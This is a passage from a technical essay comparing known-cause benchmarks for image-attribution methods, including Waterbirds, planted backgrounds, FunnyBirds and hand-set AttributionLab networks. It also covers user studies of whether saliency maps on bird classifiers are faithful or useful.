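| VGG-16 | similar | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| ResNet-50 | random | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| ResNet-50 | similar | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.12 | 0.16 |

Recall is low because the highlighted regions are tiny, about 0.5% of the image for VGG-16 and 2% for ResNet-50. The precision figures are less impressive than they look, because Wang and Vasconcelos count the most dissimilar 80% of all combinations of part and species pair as correct. When the alternative species is chosen at random, picking a visible part by chance would therefore give a precision of roughly 0.80, if all parts were visible equally often. SCOUT is barely above that, and the older method is below it. The chance level should be lower for similar species, since they differ in fewer parts, but the paper does not report it.

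The correct answers are also based on the birds rather than on the features the network uses, and the network may separate the two albatrosses by their wings or by the colour of the sea. SCOUT's test is more demanding than the pointing game, but both measure plausibility.

### Waterbirds

A known-cause test avoids this problem by arranging in advance what the network relies on. Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019) built a suitable dataset in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, although they were studying training methods rather than attribution. They cut the birds out of the CUB-200-2011 photographs, pasted them onto new backgrounds, and grouped the 200 species into two classes, waterbirds (such as gulls, pelicans and mallards) and landbirds. The water backgrounds show oceans or lakes, and the land backgrounds show bamboo or broadleaf forest.

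In the training set, 95% of the birds of each class appear on the matching background. *Mind the GAP* (2024) lists the number of images in each group:

| Group | Training | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 2,255 |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 2,255 |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 642 |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 642 |

The balanced test set makes it possible to check how much a network relies on the background. A network that looked only at the background would have an average accuracy of 95% when the groups are weighted as in training, but it would get every bird on the wrong background wrong. Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 in several ways and reported its accuracy on average and on the worst of the four groups:

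| Training | Average | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, until it fits the training set | 97.3% | 60.0% |
| Ordinary, strong penalty on large weights | 95.7% | 21.3% |
| Ordinary, stopped after one pass | 93.8% | 6.7% |
| Group-robust, strong penalty on large weights | 96.6% | 84.6% |

Group-robust training minimises the loss on the worst group instead of the average loss. The first network is the standard one, but it is a poor test with a known cause. It classifies 60% of the worst group correctly, so it must use the bird as well as the background, and nobody knows how a faithful map should divide the attribution between them. The third network is very close to one that uses only the background, so a map that highlights the bird is probably wrong.

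The second and fourth networks would make an even better test as a pair. They have the same architecture and nearly the same average accuracy, but they rely on the background to very different degrees. A faithful method should put more attribution on the bird and less on the background for the fourth network than for the second. A method that outlines the bird for both would have high overlap scores but fail this test. The test only requires knowing which network relies more on the background, not the exact attribution for either.

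*AIM* uses both the standard version of Waterbirds and one in which every training bird appears on its matching background. In the fully matched version, the background predicts the training label as well as the bird does. *AIM* also uses the energy score, but to evaluate the networks. A higher score can mean that a network relies more on the bird or that its maps favour the bird whatever the network relies on, so the score can't also show that the maps are faithful.

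### Birds on sky, dogs on bamboo

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) tested attribution methods against a planted background. They trained a small network to tell CUB birds from dogs, with every bird pasted onto a sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest. To check that the network relied on the background, they showed it skies and forests with no animal in them. It gave 97% of these images the label paired with their background in training.

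This shows that the background is sufficient for the prediction, but the network may still use the animal. Images of birds on bamboo would have tested whether it does. If the network classified them as dogs, the background would clearly outweigh the bird.

Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps of 15 methods with two reference maps. One gives all the attribution to the background and none to the animal. The other weights that ideal map by the method's own attributions for the background without the animal. They measured agreement with the structural similarity index, which is 1 for identical images. A random map scores almost exactly 0. Some of the results were:

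| Method | Ideal background map | Weighted background map |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Plain gradient | 0.62 | 0.83 |
| LIME | 0.59 | 0.88 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.58 | 0.82 |
| VarGrad | 0.075 | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 0.063 | 0.89 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the methods can reveal the planted background, and that both reference maps support this. But VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared have by far the lowest similarity to the ideal map and the highest to the weighted one. The weighted map depends on the method's own output, so a high score may only mean that the method's map hardly changes when the animal is removed. Both methods also tend to produce mostly dark maps with a few bright spots, and two mostly dark images are similar whatever the spots mean.

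VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared may not have failed either, despite their low scores on the ideal map. Planting a background determines the kind of evidence the network uses, but not which pixels it relies on. A network can recognise a sky from a few patches of blue, and a faithful map would then mark only those patches. Both methods also did far better than random in Hooker and colleagues' retraining test.

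Other tests in the paper change the network or the labels. When Adebayo and colleagues reset the weights in a trained network's higher layers, the maps of some methods that modify backpropagation stayed the same. This is strong evidence against those methods, because a map that is the same for a trained network and a partly random one can't show what the trained one learned. The methods also produced similar maps for a training photograph whether its label was right or wrong, with similarities from 0.73 to 0.99. This is weaker evidence against them, because a network that has memorised a wrong label for a sparrow may still use the pixels that show the bird.

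The experimenters in the background test knew where to look for the misleading cue. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), a follow-up to the debugging tests, argues that this makes the task too easy. It finds that explanations often confirm a misleading cue that someone already suspects but are poor at revealing an unexpected one.

Researchers can also use a planted cause to check a faithfulness metric. *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness* (2023) follows Adebayo and colleagues in building a model with a known misleading correlation, then runs its own "trend tests" of faithfulness on it. SG-IG-SQ, a variant of Integrated Gradients, did better than the original on these tests. The paper then compares this result with how well the methods expose the planted correlation. The deletion score on the bird images needs the same kind of check.

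### FunnyBirds

Pasted backgrounds can't show whether a map ranks the beak and the wings correctly. Testing that requires removing a part, such as the beak, without leaving a hole in the image. *FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) made this possible with cartoon birds inspired by CUB-200-2011. A program renders each bird in 3D from a neutral body and five parts, choosing from 4 beaks, 3 pairs of eyes, 4 pairs of feet, 9 tails and 6 pairs of wings, which gives 2,592 combinations. Fifty random combinations are the species. The program also varies the viewpoint, the lighting and the objects in the background.

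The dataset has 50,000 training images and 500 test images. In half of the training images, the program leaves out a random number of parts, from none to all five. The label then gives equal probability to every species that has all the remaining parts. Because the network has trained on birds with missing parts, its output for a bird without a beak reflects the missing evidence rather than damage to the image. Hesse and colleagues also found that accuracy was at chance when all the parts were removed, which shows that the background does not reveal the species.

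To compare a map with the network, they add up the attribution within each part. They then remove the parts one at a time, record how far the species' logit falls, and correlate the two lists. If $\rho_n$ is the Spearman correlation for image $n$, the correctness score is

$$\text{Correctness}=\frac12+\frac1{2N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\rho_n.$$

A random map scores about 0.5. Two other scores measure completeness and contrastivity. Completeness is high if the marked parts are enough for the prediction, removing them changes that prediction, and the map leaves out irrelevant parts. Contrastivity is high if the map moves to the right parts when it explains a different species. The overall score is the mean of all three scores.

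| Method | VGG-16, correctness | VGG-16, overall | ResNet-50, correctness | ResNet-50, overall | ViT-B/16, correctness | ViT-B/16, overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.85 | 0.59 | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.82 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| RISE | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Gradient times image | 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.57 |

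BagNet has the highest overall score in the study, 0.90. It is a network that adds up evidence from small patches of the image and so produces its own map. Integrated Gradients does best on average among the general-purpose methods. LIME's overall score of only about 0.30 is not comparable with the others, because Hesse and colleagues entered zeros for two of its three scores. They treat LIME's output as a list of important pixels without degrees of importance, so they could not compute those two. Its remaining score, completeness, is 0.86 to 0.91, among the best.

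Every method in the table has poor correctness on the ResNet-50, the network closest to the one in Chen and colleagues' comparison. A score of 0.59 corresponds to an average correlation of 0.18 between the attributions and the actual effects. The methods' scores span only 0.05, and a second training run changed Integrated Gradients' score by 0.022. Hesse and colleagues conclude that existing methods find important areas fairly well but do not reliably show how important each one is.

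Two of the components of completeness are close relatives of insertion and deletion. The preservation check keeps only the parts that a map marks as important and asks whether the prediction stays the same. The deletion check removes those parts and asks whether it changes. The published scores allow a comparison of the resulting rankings, again with Spearman correlations:

| Rankings compared | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
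|---|---|---|---|
| Preservation check and deletion check | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Deletion check and correctness | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.04 |

The first row includes six methods each for VGG-16 and ResNet-50 and eight for ViT-B/16. The second row has one fewer for each model because LIME has no correctness score.

With clean removal, keeping parts and deleting parts give almost the same ranking, whereas the deletion and insertion rankings on the bird leaderboard have a correlation of only 0.43. Some of the closer agreement comes from the design of the two checks rather than from clean removal, because both use the same set of marked parts, and a map that marks all five parts would pass both.

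The second row matters more for the dispute over faithfulness. On two of the three networks, the methods that pass the deletion check more often are no better at ranking parts by importance. These correlations are very imprecise because they cover only five to seven methods. But they suggest that a map can include the parts whose removal changes the prediction and still rank them badly, even when the removal does no damage.

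The correctness score also has a weakness, because it removes only one part at a time. A tail and a pair of wings can form 54 combinations, so these two parts alone would identify about 40% of the 50 species. If the feet are also distinctive, the network can often identify the species without any one of the three, so removing each separately understates its contribution. Hesse and colleagues accept that their ground truth assumes a simplified model that processes each part separately.

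### Networks with hand-set weights

FunnyBirds still relies on removing parts to measure what a trained network uses. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) wanted to know what a network uses without having to experiment on it. They point out that designing the images is not enough, because a network can reach perfect accuracy without using everything the designers intended. In one of their examples, objects in the centre and at the edge of an image were both meant to matter, but the trained network ignored the centre and was still 100% accurate.

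They therefore set the weights themselves. Their main network looks at an image with patches of several colours on a plain background and reports which patch colour covers the most pixels. Its first part detects exact colours. For a target colour $(R,G,B)$ and a pixel $(r,g,b)$, it computes

$$C(r,g,b)=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(I_R(r)+I_G(g)+I_B(b)-2\big),$$

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0, and each $I$ is 1 if its value matches and 0 otherwise. If all three values match, $C$ is $3-2=1$; if only two match, it is 0. The rest of the network counts the matching pixels, and the count is the logit for that colour. Every pixel of the winning colour supports the answer equally, every pixel of another patch colour counts against it, and the background does nothing. The network has 17 layers and 675,033 weights, so it is comparable in size to a small trained one.

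Zhang and colleagues grade maps with a form of precision and recall that uses the attribution values. If $g_j$ is 1 for a relevant pixel and 0 otherwise, precision is

$$\text{Precision}=\frac{\sum_j|a_j g_j|}{\sum_j|a_j|}.$$

For a map without negative values, this formula is the energy-based pointing game. The formula measures faithfulness here because $g$ marks the pixels that the network uses. The outline in a bird photograph shows only where the bird is, so there the formula measures plausibility.

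Several methods passed or failed depending on their settings. Integrated Gradients failed when it started from a black image but passed when it started from the true background colour, a very dark grey. LIME's result depended on which program divided the image into segments. Grad-CAM passed as a way of finding pixels that support the answer, after the researchers smoothed the reference map to allow for the blurriness of Grad-CAM's maps.

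They then checked the removal metrics. In one version of the network, unfamiliar colours have no effect. In another, any pixel that is neither a patch colour nor the background colour activates extra channels with random connections, which makes the counts unpredictable. This imitates the damage that a black patch may do to a trained network. The table gives the Spearman correlation between each metric's ranking of methods and the ranking by the known answer:

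| Metric | Unfamiliar colours harmless | Unfamiliar colours disruptive |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Insertion | 0.42 | 0.02 |
| Sensitivity-n | 0.81 | 0.65 |

Disruption lowers all three correlations and leaves the insertion ranking unrelated to the correct ranking. Insertion may be affected most because it starts from an image made entirely of fill. If the fill is an unfamiliar colour, the extra channels are active almost everywhere until most of the image has been restored.

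Even without disruption, deletion and insertion agree only moderately with the known answer. This may be partly because the known-answer score uses the attribution values, while deletion and insertion use only the order of the pixels. Sensitivity-n, which also uses the values, agrees best. The correlations are also rough, since the paper discusses seven attribution methods, some with several settings, and a ranking with ten entries would need a correlation of about 0.65 to differ significantly from zero.

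### Whether the synthetic results transfer

A defender of the bird benchmark could object that a colour counter has little in common with a ResNet-101 that has learned 200 species. Zhang and colleagues concede that their network does not fully resemble a trained one. They claim that a method that fails in a simple, controlled setting is unreliable elsewhere, but they do not claim that a method that passes is faithful.

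The claim about failures also has limits. Integrated Gradients failed with a black starting image because the true blank was a different colour, but a bird photograph has no true blank, so that error can't occur there. The designers also chose how strong the disruption was. The high insertion scores on the ResNet-101 suggest that it can handle images that are partly fill, so the insertion correlation of 0.02 is probably an underestimate for that network, at least for smooth maps.

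In another respect, the colour counter is too easy. Each pixel adds a fixed amount to a logit, so the counter has hardly any of the interactions between regions that complicate deletion and insertion on a bird network. If deletion agrees only moderately with the truth even on the counter, we have little reason to expect better agreement on a trained network.

FunnyBirds is harder to dismiss because its networks are ordinary ones that learned from images. When Hesse and colleagues tried real background photographs and textured parts, the networks learned to ignore them and the results hardly changed. But the cartoon birds differ most from CUB-200-2011 in their backgrounds, which contain no information about the species, while the background of an albatross photograph does. Training on birds with missing parts probably also encourages the networks to use every part, as masked training does,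 whereas Chen and colleagues' network may not use them all. Hesse and colleagues recommend using FunnyBirds alongside benchmarks of natural images.

The tests with planted backgrounds use the photographs most like the benchmark's, but their correct answers are the least precise. An intermediate experiment would train a ResNet-101 on all 200 species, with a small coloured mark added to the photographs of some species. Moving the mark to photographs of other species would show how strongly the network relies on it. The experimenters could then compute each method's deletion score and the share of its attribution that falls on the mark, and correlate the two. A high correlation would support the deletion score for the kind of network and photographs the benchmark uses, although a compact mark is easier to locate than a bird's markings.

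### Whether people can use the maps

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested whether explanations help people, in 19 studies with 950 participants. On CUB-200-2011, people who saw a prediction with its Grad-CAM map believed 72.4% of the correct predictions, but also 67.2% of the incorrect ones. In another task, participants saw four possible predictions, each with its own map, and had to choose the correct one. They succeeded 71.2% of the time when the network was right and 26.4% when it was wrong, compared with 25% for guessing. The overlap between map and object, as measured by the pointing game and the two related measures, had almost no correlation with people's confidence in the prediction. These results don't show that the maps were unfaithful. Faithful maps for two similar sparrows may both highlight the face, so people can't use them to tell which prediction is right. An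 unfaithful map that outlines the bird can be very convincing. Usefulness also depends on the viewer and the task, so it needs its own test, and a good result on that test doesn't show that a map is faithful.

The results of such studies also depend on their design. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that *HIVE* asked people to rate vague qualities on a fine scale, which people do unreliably. It adds that *HIVE* did not accurately present how networks with built-in maps reach a decision.

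Adebayo and colleagues asked 54 people to decide whether a dog-breed classifier was ready for sale. When the classifier relied on the background, participants gave it a median rating of 2 out of 5 with plain gradient or SmoothGrad maps and 3 with Integrated Gradients. Most participants noticed that the maps highlighted the wrong part of the image, yet some still recommended the classifier. Participants more firmly rejected a classifier trained on wrong labels, but mainly because they could see that its predictions were wrong.

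Wang and Vasconcelos found a clearer benefit when they used maps to teach people to distinguish two similar warblers. After seeing ten pairs of photographs with SCOUT's regions highlighted, students identified 95% of the test birds correctly. Accuracy was 77% with whole photographs and 60% with random highlighted regions. But the highlights could have taught students how the birds differ just as well if the network had relied on other features.
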